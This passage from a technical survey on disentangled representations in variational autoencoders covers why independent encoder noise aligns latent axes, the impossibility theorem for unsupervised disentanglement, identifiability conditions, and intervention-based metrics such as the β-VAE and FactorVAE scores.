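The determinant of S(x) grows with the noise, so a β above 1 favours noisier encodings. Codes from different images then overlap, and the decoder sometimes confuses them. Burgess and colleagues note that these mistakes increase the reconstruction error least when neighbouring codes belong to similar images, which favours a smooth code. On images of blurred dots at different positions, their standard VAE spread the two coordinates over four units, with sudden jumps, while a model with β = 150 used two units and varied smoothly. However, a smooth code can still be rotated so that each unit mixes several factors.

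On dSprites, Mathieu and colleagues found no gain in disentanglement from raising β under the usual prior. Higgins and colleagues had reported a large gain, but using a different score. Mathieu and colleagues averaged each result over 100 networks, and scores varied widely between training runs. A prior with a different variance for each unit did improve the scores. This prior breaks the symmetry because rotating the codes changes their divergence from it.

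### How independent noise favours particular axes

The proof works only if the encoder can produce the rotated covariance R S Rᵀ. If two units have noise variances 0.01 and 0.25, a 45-degree rotation makes both variances 0.13 and gives the units a covariance of magnitude 0.12. A standard VAE encoder outputs variances but no covariances, so it can't represent this noise. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that β may affect disentanglement indirectly through this restriction.

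Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, base their explanation on it. They assume that training has divided the units into passive ones, which the decoder ignores, and active ones with very little noise. This assumption is realistic, since their simplified KL term, which relies on this division, stayed within 3% of the true value for at least 90% of training in every experiment.

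Near a given code, the decoder is approximately linear. Its Jacobian J is a matrix whose column cⱼ records how the pixels change when unit j increases slightly. Noise with variances σⱼ² in the active units then causes an average squared error of

E‖Jε‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²

while the KL cost of keeping the noise small is, up to a constant, −½ Σⱼ log σⱼ². For a fixed cost, the product of the σⱼ is fixed. The best use of that budget is to give the least noise to the units with the largest effect on the image.

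Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two units and three pixels. The columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3. If K = σ₁σ₂ is fixed, the smallest possible error is

2 √(50 × 3) K ≈ 24.5K

After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to about 52.4K. Both units now affect the image by similar amounts, so giving one unit more precision than the other reduces the error less.

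In general, the smallest error depends on the product of the column lengths. A rotation doesn't change the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span, and for a given area the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. The original columns are almost perpendicular, so the best rotation lowers the error only slightly, to 23.2K. An encoder with a full covariance matrix could reach 23.2K in any rotation by tilting its noise to match. Mathieu's theorem applies to this kind of encoder, and Rolínek's applies to encoders that can't tilt their noise.

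Rolínek and colleagues show that at every optimum, the decoder's columns are perpendicular at every training image. However, they optimise the local rotations and noise levels directly, holding other parts of the loss fixed, and do not prove that a neural network will reach such an optimum. They tested the idea by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix. The table gives their dSprites results. Distance from alignment is 0 when the columns are exactly perpendicular, and the disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1.

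| Model | Distance from alignment | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, independent noise | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Standard VAE, independent noise | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Plain autoencoder, no noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |

A random decoder had a distance of 1.86, so giving the encoder full covariance removed nearly all the alignment. This is good evidence that independent noise matters, although a score of 0.33 is still low.

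### Later analyses

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, likewise found that a diagonal covariance drives the decoder towards perpendicular columns. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the approximations in this work with an exact identity. If the decoder's output g(z) has Gaussian pixel noise of variance s², the best covariance matrix Σ for an image satisfies

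Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βs²)) E[ JᵀJ − (x − g(z))ᵀH ]

where H contains the decoder's second derivatives and the average is over the encoder's distribution. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the inner products of different columns, and they vanish when the columns are perpendicular. A diagonal Σ can satisfy the identity only if the whole average is diagonal, so training favours decoders for which it is. But an average can be diagonal without each part being diagonal at every point, and Allen accordingly describes a tendency, not a guarantee.

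Allen also shows that perpendicular columns are not enough for disentanglement, which he defines in terms of independent components of the data's distribution. The strength of each unit's effect must also not depend on the other units. Even the true factors of dSprites seem to fail this second condition, because rotating a large heart changes more pixels than rotating a small one.

Perpendicular columns need not correspond to the factors, either. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Zietlow and colleagues that the mechanism disentangles the factors only when the variance structure of the data matches them. The mechanism is therefore more likely to separate position from size, which affect the pixels to different degrees, than horizontal from vertical position, whose effects are about equally strong.

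Independence across the data set may settle such ties. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) argues that VAEs need two pressures: the prior favours units that are independent over the whole data set, and the diagonal covariance favours units whose effects are perpendicular around each image. Suppose horizontal and vertical movements have equally strong, perpendicular effects on the pixels. If one unit encodes the sum of the two positions and another encodes their difference, the units' effects are still perpendicular, but the units are dependent. The encoder could remove the dependence by stretching each position into a normal variable before taking the sum and difference. However, equal steps in the stretched variables move the shape further near the centre than near the edge. At most positions the horizontal and vertical effects are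 then unequal, so the effects of the sum and difference units are no longer perpendicular. Only a code with one unit for horizontal position and another for vertical position can satisfy both conditions.

Simon and colleagues support this with normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn data into simple noise and back. Training a flow also penalises total correlation, yet standard flows do not generally disentangle. When the researchers replaced the diagonal Gaussian encoder distribution of a β-VAE with a more flexible one built from a flow, all five disentanglement scores fell on both data sets. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, for instance, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered scenes with one object each. This result agrees with Rolínek's comparison, which isolates the cause better because the flow changes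 more than the covariance.

Santamaria and colleagues trained models with three latent channels on natural images. In the VAE, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colour axes, red–green and blue–yellow, as Rolínek's account predicts. But the channels of a plain autoencoder aligned with the same axes, even though it has no encoder noise and its objective favours no orientation. So something other than independent noise can produce the alignment, at least for colour.

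## Whether unlabelled data can determine the factors

Mathieu's argument shows that rotating the code can leave the β-VAE loss unchanged, so it concerns only one training objective. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a more basic limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Images alone, however many there are, do not contain enough information to single out the factors unless one makes further assumptions about how the images arose.

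### The impossibility theorem

Let v₁, …, v_d be two or more independent factors with a joint density p(v) = Πᵢ p(vᵢ). The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible factor values to itself, such that

1. every output depends on every input, so ∂fᵢ/∂vⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point, and
2. f(v) has the same distribution as v.

Suppose that a simulator g turns the factors v into an image, x = g(v). Let f be an invertible function that maps v to new factors, v′ = f(v), which have the same distribution as v, and suppose that changing any single factor in v changes every factor in v′. A second simulator, g′(v′) = g(f⁻¹(v′)), then produces the same images as g with the same probabilities, so a method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two simulators. If its representation has one unit for each factor of g, then each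 unit mixes the factors of g′.

For two standard normal factors, a rotation proves the theorem. Their joint density is

p(v₁, v₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(v₁² + v₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now let

v₁′ = v₁ cos θ − v₂ sin θ

v₂′ = v₁ sin θ + v₂ cos θ

A rotation preserves distances and areas, so v′ has the same density as v. The four partial derivatives are cos θ, −sin θ, sin θ and cos θ, which are all nonzero unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Each of the remaining angles between 0 and 360 degrees gives a different function f, so there are infinitely many such functions.

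Other distributions need two more steps. Let Fᵢ be the cumulative distribution function of factor i, and Φ that of the standard normal. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, note that

hᵢ(vᵢ) = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(vᵢ))

turns any factor with a bounded density into a standard normal variable. One can therefore transform each factor to a Gaussian, apply a rotation R that has no zero entries, and transform back:

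f = h⁻¹ ∘ R ∘ h

By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂vⱼ is the product of the slope of hⱼ, the entry Rᵢⱼ and the slope of hᵢ⁻¹. All three are non-zero wherever the density is positive. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.9, 0.5) moves to about (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the first factor changes both outputs.

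The dSprites factors take separate values and have no density, but it is easy to find a similar code for them. With the columns and rows again numbered from 0 to 31, let

z₁ = (column + row) mod 32

z₂ = (column + 2 × row) mod 32

Subtracting z₁ from z₂ (mod 32) gives the row, and the column follows. Every pair of values occurs equally often, so z₁ and z₂ are uniform and independent, like the column and the row. But moving one step to the right changes both z₁ and z₂.

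### The link to nonlinear ICA

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent component analysis cannot uniquely recover the original sources when the mixing can be an arbitrary non-linear function. Buchholz and colleagues describe two ways of constructing false solutions.

One way applies to factors that are uniform over a square. Choose a point inside the square and rotate everything around it, by an angle that depends on the distance from the point and falls to zero before the edge. Each thin ring turns as a whole, so the distribution stays uniform, but the two coordinates mix. The other way, the Darmois construction, turns almost any two observed variables into independent ones:

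u₁ = F(x₁), u₂ = F(x₂ | x₁)

Here F(x₂ | x₁) is the cumulative distribution of x₂ given x₁. Both outputs are uniform, and they are independent even if x₁ and x₂ are not. So finding independent components with a flexible enough function is not evidence that those components produced the data.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work. They consider their theorem new mainly because it explicitly constructs factors that are completely entangled with the original ones, so that each new factor depends on every original factor.

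Unlabelled data can determine the factors in linear ICA, provided that at most one factor is Gaussian. A class of models is identifiable if any two of its members that generate the same data have the same factors, apart from harmless changes such as their order and scale. Linear ICA is identifiable because it allows relatively few maps from factors to data, whereas models that allow arbitrary non-linear maps are not identifiable.

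### What the theorem rules out

By the theorem, no method is guaranteed to recover the factors from images alone for every simulator with independent factors. More images or a larger network would not help, because each image has the same probability under both simulators. Penalising total correlation does not help either, since both sets of factors are independent.

But the theorem doesn't imply that a method will fail on a particular data set. It covers all possible simulators, and a real one may have structure that the alternatives lack. For instance, the modular code for dSprites jumps from 31 to 0 between some neighbouring positions. In this case, a method that favours smooth codes would correctly reject it.

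Such a built-in preference is called an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs an inductive bias in the model, so that training selects particular solutions, and data whose structure matches that bias, so that those solutions are the right ones. They proved the theorem only for independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### Extra information about the factors

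One way round the theorem is to observe something besides the images. In a 2020 paper, Ilyes Khemakhem, Diederik Kingma and Aapo Hyvärinen used an auxiliary variable, such as a class label. They assumed that the factors are independent within each class, that their distributions come from a family that includes the normal distribution, and that these distributions differ sufficiently between classes. Suppose that two normal factors both have variance 1 in class A, but variances 4 and 1 in class B. A 45-degree rotation keeps them independent in class A but gives them a covariance of 1.5 in class B, which rules out this rotation.

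In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) summarise the guarantee as recovery up to a linear transformation and a separate transformation of each component. This is weaker than one unit per factor because the linear transformation may still mix factors.

Another way to determine the factors is to use pairs of images that share some of them, which Locatello and colleagues studied in 2020. Suppose two images show a shape in the same position but at sizes that differ by Δ. In a perfect code, only the size unit changes. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, both units change, by 0.50Δ and 0.87Δ. A method that assumes one factor is the same in both images can therefore reject the rotated code without knowing the value of either factor. If different pairs share different factors, so that together they single out each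 one, this should be enough to recover every factor up to order and rescaling.

### Restrictions on the generating map

Another option is to keep the images unlabelled and restrict the function that produces them. The table lists the results that Buchholz and colleagues prove or cite for independent factors.

| Restriction on the map from factors to data | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Linear | The factors, up to order and scale, if at most one is Gaussian |
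| Conformal (preserves angles) | The factors, up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale, under mild conditions on their distributions |
| Perpendicular effects (the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular) | A local result only |
| Volume-preserving | Not the factors, even if their distribution is known |

Near any point, a conformal map looks like a rotation combined with a change of scale. This is a severe restriction, imposing five equations on the Jacobian in three dimensions, whereas preserving volume imposes one. Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to the motion of a solid and volume-preserving maps to the motion of a liquid, which can be stirred.

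Maps with perpendicular effects are more flexible than conformal ones, because the factors may affect the data with different strengths. VAE training also favours them. Buchholz and colleagues proved that gradually deforming such a map in the interior of the factors' range, with the edges fixed, must change the data distribution or make the effects no longer perpendicular. Other solutions may still exist that no gradual deformation can reach.

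There are also known exceptions. If points in the plane have a standard normal distribution, their horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, and so are their distance from the centre and their direction. In both coordinate systems, the grid lines meet at right angles. Buchholz and colleagues consider such cases atypical and conjecture that most maps of this class are identifiable.

### Perpendicular effects and all combinations

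Simon and colleagues prove full identifiability when varying any two different factors changes the pixels in perpendicular directions, whatever the current factor values are. The proof also assumes that the map from factors to pixels is invertible, free of noise and real-analytic, which means that its Taylor series matches it near every point.

This is a local condition, and their two main results combine it with different global conditions. In Proposition 1, the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The map must also meet a condition at the ends of each factor's range, which excludes the polar coordinates above because the direction has no effect at distance zero. In Proposition 2, the factors may depend on each other, but their ranges must be bounded and every combination of values must be possible. In both cases, the data determine the factors up to order and a rescaling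 of each one, as the strict form of the definition requires.

Requiring every combination of factor values to occur is much weaker than requiring the factors to be independent. If two binary factors are equal 90% of the time, they are strongly dependent, but all four combinations can still occur. If they are always equal, two of the four combinations are missing, and no amount of unlabelled data could show that there are two factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, though a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

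The proof of Proposition 2 compares two models that generate the same data. With two factors, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Rescale the factors of each model so that they fill a unit square, and let ψ be the function that takes the factors of one model to those of the other.
2. Since both models have perpendicular effects, the Jacobian of ψ is a diagonal matrix times R times another diagonal matrix, where R is a rotation or reflection that may vary from point to point.
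3. ψ is smooth up to the boundary, so it maps corners to corners and edges to edges. On an edge, R can therefore only swap the axes or reverse them, and it stays constant along the edge.
4. At a corner, R does not change when either factor varies alone. By a further assumption, it then doesn't change when both vary together.
5. R is real-analytic, so it is constant over the whole square. Each factor in one model then depends on just one factor in the other.

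Simon and colleagues call the assumption in step 4 the absence of "purely joint variation". They argue that an effect that appears only when several factors change together would not belong to any of them. The abstract does not mention this assumption, but Proposition 2 is false without it.

To see this, let the data be points (x, y) in a unit square, with x and y as the factors. Now define

a = x + 0.1 sin(πx) cos(πy)

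The lines of constant a are slightly bent vertical lines. Each curve that crosses them at right angles has a constant b, equal to the curve's height at the left edge. Then a and b both run from 0 to 1, all their combinations occur, and their effects are perpendicular everywhere. But a depends on both x and y. The bent grid is aligned with the straight one along every edge and turns away from it only inside the square, which is the kind of joint variation that the assumption excludes. A class of models that satisfies the assumption can contain the straight grid or the bent one, but not both, and the data do not show which one it should contain.

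(This example does not affect Proposition 1, where the factors must also be independent.)

Simon and colleagues tested their results on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. They trained 720 normalising flows, half of them with a penalty on effects that were not perpendicular. All the models fitted the data about equally well. The ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. However, the functions that generated the data were built to have perpendicular effects, so the experiment doesn't show how often this holds for real images.

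### How far the results conflict

Simon and colleagues' findings are logically compatible with the impossibility result, although they write that the findings challenge it. Theorem 1 places no restriction on the simulator. For data that meet the assumptions of Proposition 1, Theorem 1's alternative factors still exist and generate the same images, but they violate one of the other assumptions, typically that effects are perpendicular. Locatello and colleagues had explicitly allowed for results of this kind, and perpendicularity is an inductive bias of the sort they asked for.

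The disagreement is over what counts as a factor. Locatello and colleagues treat the factors as fixed in advance by the simulator and ask whether a method finds them. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, rather than something to verify in each data set. If a factor that people care about lacks this property, their theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be found.

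This can happen even in dSprites. Suppose the edges of the shapes are slightly blurred, so that the derivatives exist. Horizontal and vertical movements of an upright ellipse have perpendicular effects on the pixels. When the ellipse is tilted, the movements with perpendicular effects are instead those along its long and short axes, which turn with the shape. dSprites contains every combination of factor values, so the global condition isn't the obstacle.

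### Entropy-ordered flows

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, apply the same idea to photographs. Their entropy-ordered flow is a normalising flow with a normal prior, trained with an additional penalty

λ [ Σᵢ log ‖Jᵢ‖ − log |det J| ]

where Jᵢ is column i of the decoder's Jacobian J. The bracket is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. They use a penalty rather than a strict requirement because they suspect that maps with exactly perpendicular columns cannot fit every data distribution. After training, they rank the units by how much the images vary along each one.

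Galperin and Köthe compare two training runs from different random starting points, and count a unit as reproduced if the average squared cosine between its effects on the image in the two runs is at least 0.5. On small photographs of celebrities, two runs reproduced about 154 units. Tuned VAEs with 32 units reproduced at most 16, and ordinary flows reproduced none.

Reproducible units are not necessarily the true factors, though. Galperin and Köthe aim only for reproducible units, since nobody knows the true factors of a photograph. They also ran PCA on the same images with added noise, and it reproduced about 653 components. On dSprites, where the factors are known, a flow with the same penalty weight (λ = 1) scored only 0.07 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement measure, against 0.25 for β-TCVAE. On 3D Shapes, the flow scored higher than β-TCVAE, with 0.52 against 0.42.

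### The cost of independence when factors are correlated

Proposition 2 allows the factors to be correlated, but many VAE methods penalise dependence between units. Łazęcka and Szczurek studied labelled variables, with the aim of matching each unit to one variable. They proved that when the variables are correlated, making the units independent involves a trade-off.

Łazęcka and Szczurek start from a representation and consider all the invertible linear transformations of it that give every unit a variance of 1. They define alignment as the correlation between each unit and its own labelled variable, added up over all the pairs. The theorem orders the best alignment that one can achieve under different requirements:

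exclusive ≤ uncorrelated ≤ intermediate ≤ unconstrained

"Exclusive" means that each unit has zero correlation with every variable except its own. "Uncorrelated" means that the units have zero correlation with one another, which makes them independent if they are jointly Gaussian. The intermediate solutions move from the uncorrelated solution to the unconstrained one as a parameter rises from 0 to 1.

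Take two variables, height and weight, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that the representation contains both without error. Without further constraints, the best units are simply height and weight. The best uncorrelated units are

z₁ = 1.49 × height − 0.75 × weight

z₂ = 1.49 × weight − 0.75 × height

and the exclusive ones are

z₁ = (height − 0.8 × weight) / 0.6

z₂ = (weight − 0.8 × height) / 0.6

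The table gives the resulting correlations, including those for the solution with the parameter at one half.

| Requirement | With its own variable | With the other variable | Between the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Intermediate | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Exclusive | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

Each variable can be drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Height and weight are then about 37 degrees apart. Two uncorrelated units must be 90 degrees apart, so the best option is to turn each about 27 degrees away from its variable, which gives a correlation of 0.89 with that variable. An exclusive height unit must be 90 degrees from weight, which puts it 53 degrees from height and gives a correlation of 0.6 with height.

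Part of the ordering is obvious, since removing a constraint cannot make the best solution worse. But neither exclusivity nor uncorrelatedness implies the other, so Łazęcka and Szczurek use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that exclusive units never align better than uncorrelated ones. All the requirements give the same alignment only in a special case, which in this example is when height and weight are uncorrelated.

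The exclusive unit for height measures how tall someone is for their weight. It contains no linear information about weight, but it has also lost most of what height and weight have in common, so a unit that follows only its own factor is not always the best record of that factor. The theorem covers only linear transformations and correlations, so a non-linear method could have a different trade-off. The theorem doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because the units that Simon and colleagues recover may remain as correlated as the factors themselves, as in the unconstrained row of the table.

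## Tests by intervention: varying one unit or fixing one factor

A tester can intervene on either the decoder or the encoder side of a trained model. In a decoder test, the tester changes one latent unit and looks at how the image changes. In an encoder test, the tester fixes or changes one generative factor and looks at which units respond. Encoder tests need images with known factors. dSprites contains every combination of factor values, so a tester can fix a factor by choosing images that share its value. Decoder tests need no labels, so they also work on photographs.

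The two kinds of test can disagree. Let x be a shape's horizontal position and s its size, and consider this skewed code:

z₁ = x, z₂ = x + s

In an encoder test, z₁ = x responds only to position x, and z₂ = x + s responds to both position and size s. The decoder must recover the factors as x = z₁ and s = z₂ − z₁. Raising z₁ while z₂ stays fixed therefore moves the shape and shrinks it, while raising z₂ changes only the size. So z₁ appears pure in the encoder test but mixed in the decoder test, and the reverse is true of z₂. This can't happen in a code that meets the strict form of the definition, where each unit depends on one factor and each factor affects one unit.

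### Latent traversals

A latent traversal is a row of images decoded while one latent unit varies and the others stay fixed. To make one, Higgins and colleagues encode a starting image and hold every unit but one at its encoded value. They move the remaining unit from −3 to 3, three standard deviations of the prior on either side of its mean, and decode the latent vector at each step. Repeating this from several starting images gives a grid with one row per starting image and one column per value of the unit.

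They made such grids for three sets of images whose factors are wholly or partly unlabelled: CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities), a set of rendered chairs, and a set of rendered faces. The table lists what single units of β-VAE appeared to control, and where the standard VAE did worse.

| Images | β | Properties that single units changed | Problems in the standard VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
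| CelebA | 250 | Direction of the head, emotion, hair style, skin colour, age and gender together, colour saturation | The unit for direction also changed emotion, gender and the presence of glasses |
| Chairs | 5 | Direction, width, leg style | The unit for width also changed the legs |
| Faces | 20 | Direction, vertical angle, lighting | The head did not turn smoothly |

Higgins and colleagues also compared β-VAE with two other models. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Training also rewards the generator for images from which another network can recover some of the latent units. DC-IGN is an autoencoder that uses partial information about the factors during training. On chairs, only β-VAE learned units for direction, width and leg style within one model, while InfoGAN's continuous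 unit followed either direction or width. But InfoGAN sometimes learned a unit for sunglasses, which β-VAE did not separate cleanly.

These results are good evidence that unsupervised training can produce units whose effects people can name, but weaker evidence that each unit controls one factor. For example, one CelebA unit turned an elderly man into a younger woman, which viewers could count as one factor or two. The comparison between models was also uneven. Many of the InfoGAN and DC-IGN pictures came from those models' original papers, so the starting images differed, and the InfoGAN units for chairs and faces ran only from −1 to 1.

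Kim and Mnih accept that traversals can expose a model that has failed to disentangle, but they consider them unsuitable for comparing methods. A fair comparison would require someone to inspect many traversals, from several starting images, training runs and stages of training, which would be slow and subjective. In their experiments on 3D Shapes, the best β-VAE and the best FactorVAE both had traversals that separated the factors. Across many training runs, however, both methods struggled with shape and size, which traversals from the best runs alone would not show.

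A viewer may also miss slight mixing. If the code is rotated by 30 degrees, raising z₁ by 1 moves the shape by 0.87 standard deviations and enlarges it by 0.50, and the change in size is easy to see. With a rotation of 5 degrees, the change in size is only 0.09. Judging by eye can still be adequate for some purposes. On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues found that the β values they would have chosen from traversals closely matched those chosen with their metric.

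### Variation predictability

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, replace the human viewer with a neural network. Their score needs a decoder but no factor labels:

1. Pick a latent unit at random and draw two latent vectors that differ only in that unit.
2. Decode both vectors and subtract one image from the other.
3. Do this for 10,000 pairs, and label each difference image with the unit that changed.
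4. Train a network on a small share of the pairs to name the unit, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
5. Repeat the whole procedure three times and average the accuracies.

The training share is 1% for dSprites and 3D Shapes (only 100 pairs) and 10% for CelebA and chairs, where the models have more units. The share is small because the network needs few examples to recognise a unit that always has the same visible effect, but many more if the effect varies from image to image. With a large training set, the network could learn the irregular effects too, and the score would no longer separate good models from bad ones.

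To check the score, Zhu and colleagues trained two types of VAE with many different settings and compared it with the FactorVAE metric, which uses the true factors. The correlation was 0.818 on 3D Shapes but only 0.555 on dSprites. Most of the disagreement on dSprites came from models with a high β, which had dropped shape and rotation while keeping position and size well separated. The score uses only the model's own images, so it cannot detect factors that are missing from them. Without the high-β models, the correlation rose to 0.785.

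On CelebA, an ordinary adversarial network scored 12.9%, InfoGAN at most 34.5%, and a network that Zhu and colleagues had trained to make its changes predictable 70.3%. FactorVAE scored highest, at 75.0%, although its images were much less realistic. FactorVAE is not trained to raise this score, so its result suggests that the score measures something more general than success at Zhu and colleagues' training objective.

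However, a unit can have a predictable effect and still change more than one factor. In the rotated code, raising z₁ always moves the shape to the right and enlarges it, while raising z₂ always moves it to the left and enlarges it. A network could learn to tell these combinations apart. Variation predictability therefore detects irregular effects better than it detects regular mixtures of factors.

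Researchers have continued to look for tests that don't need labels. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines an analysis of traversals with a sparse regression to produce a single index of how well the latent units are separated.

### The β-VAE metric

Tests on the encoder side start from known factors. An interventional metric is a score computed by fixing or changing a chosen factor and observing which latent units stay or move. Higgins and colleagues proposed the following one in *β-VAE*:

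1. Choose one of the K factors at random, such as size.
2. Generate L pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size, but every other factor varies at random.
3. Encode both images of each pair as mean representations, and take the absolute difference in each latent unit.
4. Average these differences over the L pairs. The result is one vector with an entry for each unit.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, and train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from the vector.
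6. Report the classifier's accuracy on new vectors.

Suppose a perfect code stores position in its first unit and size in its second, and both factors are standard normal. If the two members of each pair share a position, the average absolute difference is 0 in the first unit and about 1.13 in the second, which is the mean for two independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If they share a size, the two values swap. The classifier only has to identify the smaller entry. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because a more powerful one might do the disentangling itself.

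In the 2016 version, Higgins and colleagues instead changed only one factor between the two images, and the classifier predicted which one. They also divided each vector of differences by its largest entry. With a perfect code, only one unit changes in this test, whereas in the 2017 version all but one change. The 2017 version tests invariance more directly, because many factors change at once and could disturb the unit that should stay constant.

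The table gives the 2017 scores on dSprites.

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% |
| PCA, first ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Standard VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA | 42.03% |

β-VAE did about as well as DC-IGN, which had help with the factors, and far better than the standard VAE with the same architecture. But the scale needs care. The classifier chose among four factors, so guessing would give 25%, yet a network with random weights reached 44%. PCA also beat both InfoGAN and the standard VAE, although its components do not generally align with the factors. A linear classifier can weigh up all ten entries of the vector, so a factor can leave a recognisable pattern across many units without having a unit of its own.

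The four factors were the two positions, size and rotation, so the score does not measure how well the models disentangle shape. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, each time with a differently initialised classifier, and discarded the lowest fifteen of the thirty scores because a few training runs had diverged. If each copy's three scores were similar, this removed about five of the ten copies, so 99.23% describes the more successful half and is little evidence of how reliably the method works.

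A model can also score near 100% when its code doesn't allow the factors to be read accurately. In a separate test, Higgins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the exact value of each factor. Using β-VAE's code, the classifiers identified the correct horizontal position (out of 32) in 52% of cases and the correct rotation (out of 40) in 20%. Averaged over all five factors, β-VAE reached 43% and PCA 41%, despite the large gap between their disentanglement scores.

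Higgins and colleagues used the metric to study how the training data affect β-VAE. When they removed some of the intermediate factor values from dSprites, so that neighbouring images differed by larger steps, the score fell. A model trained on about 55% of the data could still disentangle the factors when the steps remained small, so the loss of training images does not fully explain the drop.

### A perfect score without rotation

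Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on this metric although it ignored rotation. It used three units, for horizontal position, vertical position and size. The classifier could still identify rotation, the fourth factor, by elimination, as the table shows. A zero means the unit does not change between the two images of a pair, and a plus means it does.

| Fixed factor | Horizontal unit | Vertical unit | Size unit |
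|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0 | + | + |
| Vertical position | + | 0 | + |
| Size | + | + | 0 |
| Rotation | + | + | + |

If all three units change, the fixed factor must be rotation. Even a linear classifier can apply this rule. Suppose each plus stands for an average difference of about 1. The classifier can score each of the first three factors as minus the difference in its unit, give rotation a constant score of −0.5, and pick the factor with the highest score. When size is fixed, it scores 0, so the classifier picks size. When rotation is fixed, the other three factors score about −1, so the classifier picks rotation.

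This works only when a single factor is missing. A model that captured neither rotation nor size would produce the same pattern whichever of the two was fixed, so the classifier would have to guess between them and would score about 75%. A perfect score with four factors therefore guarantees at most that the model has captured three of them.

Kim and Mnih had two further objections. A linear classifier can identify a factor that corresponds to a combination of units, but the definition requires a single unit. The score also depends on how the classifier is trained. For a fixed β-VAE, the score kept improving as they trained the classifier for longer. A single evaluation with 10,000 training steps took about half an hour on a graphics processor.

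### The FactorVAE metric

Kim and Mnih's replacement, usually called the FactorVAE metric, can score any representation, including those of models other than FactorVAE. It works as follows:

1. Remove any latent units that have collapsed to the prior and so carry no information.
2. Measure the standard deviation of each remaining unit over the whole data set.
3. Choose a factor k at random, and generate 100 images that all have the same value of k while the other factors vary.
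4. Encode the images, divide each unit by its standard deviation from step 2, and find the unit with the lowest variance.
5. Record that unit j together with the factor k. This is one vote.
6. Collect 800 votes, and let V_jk be the number of times that unit j came out lowest when factor k was fixed.
7. Assign each unit to the factor for which it has the most votes, C(j) = argmax_k V_jk, and report how often this rule names the fixed factor correctly.

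Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a unit from having the lowest variance simply because its values cover a small range. Locatello and colleagues use the same procedure with 64 images per vote, 10,000 votes to build the rule and 5,000 to test it. They remove units whose variance is below 0.05.

The rule cannot identify a factor by elimination, because its only input is the index of one unit. In the model that ignored rotation, all three units keep their full variance when the images have the same rotation, so the unit with the lowest measured variance is random. Each unit already belongs to another factor, so every vote for rotation counts as an error. If the rest of the code is perfect, the score is 75% instead of 100%.

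The rule also has no classifier to train, so it takes a few seconds instead of half an hour of optimisation. On dSprites, the best setting of β-VAE averaged about 0.73 over ten training runs, and the best setting of FactorVAE about 0.82. These scores are much lower than the 99% in *β-VAE*, although Kim and Mnih also used a different network and did not discard half of the scores. The two metrics correlated only moderately across their models, at 0.40.

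The majority rule can assign several units to the same factor, so the metric does not require compactness. For example, a code that stores an angle as its cosine and sine can get a perfect score, because neither unit varies when the angle is fixed and both receive votes for it. Kim and Mnih add that the metric requires images with one factor fixed and the others free to vary, which may not exist if the data lack some combinations of factors, and that it is unsuitable for factors that depend on one another.

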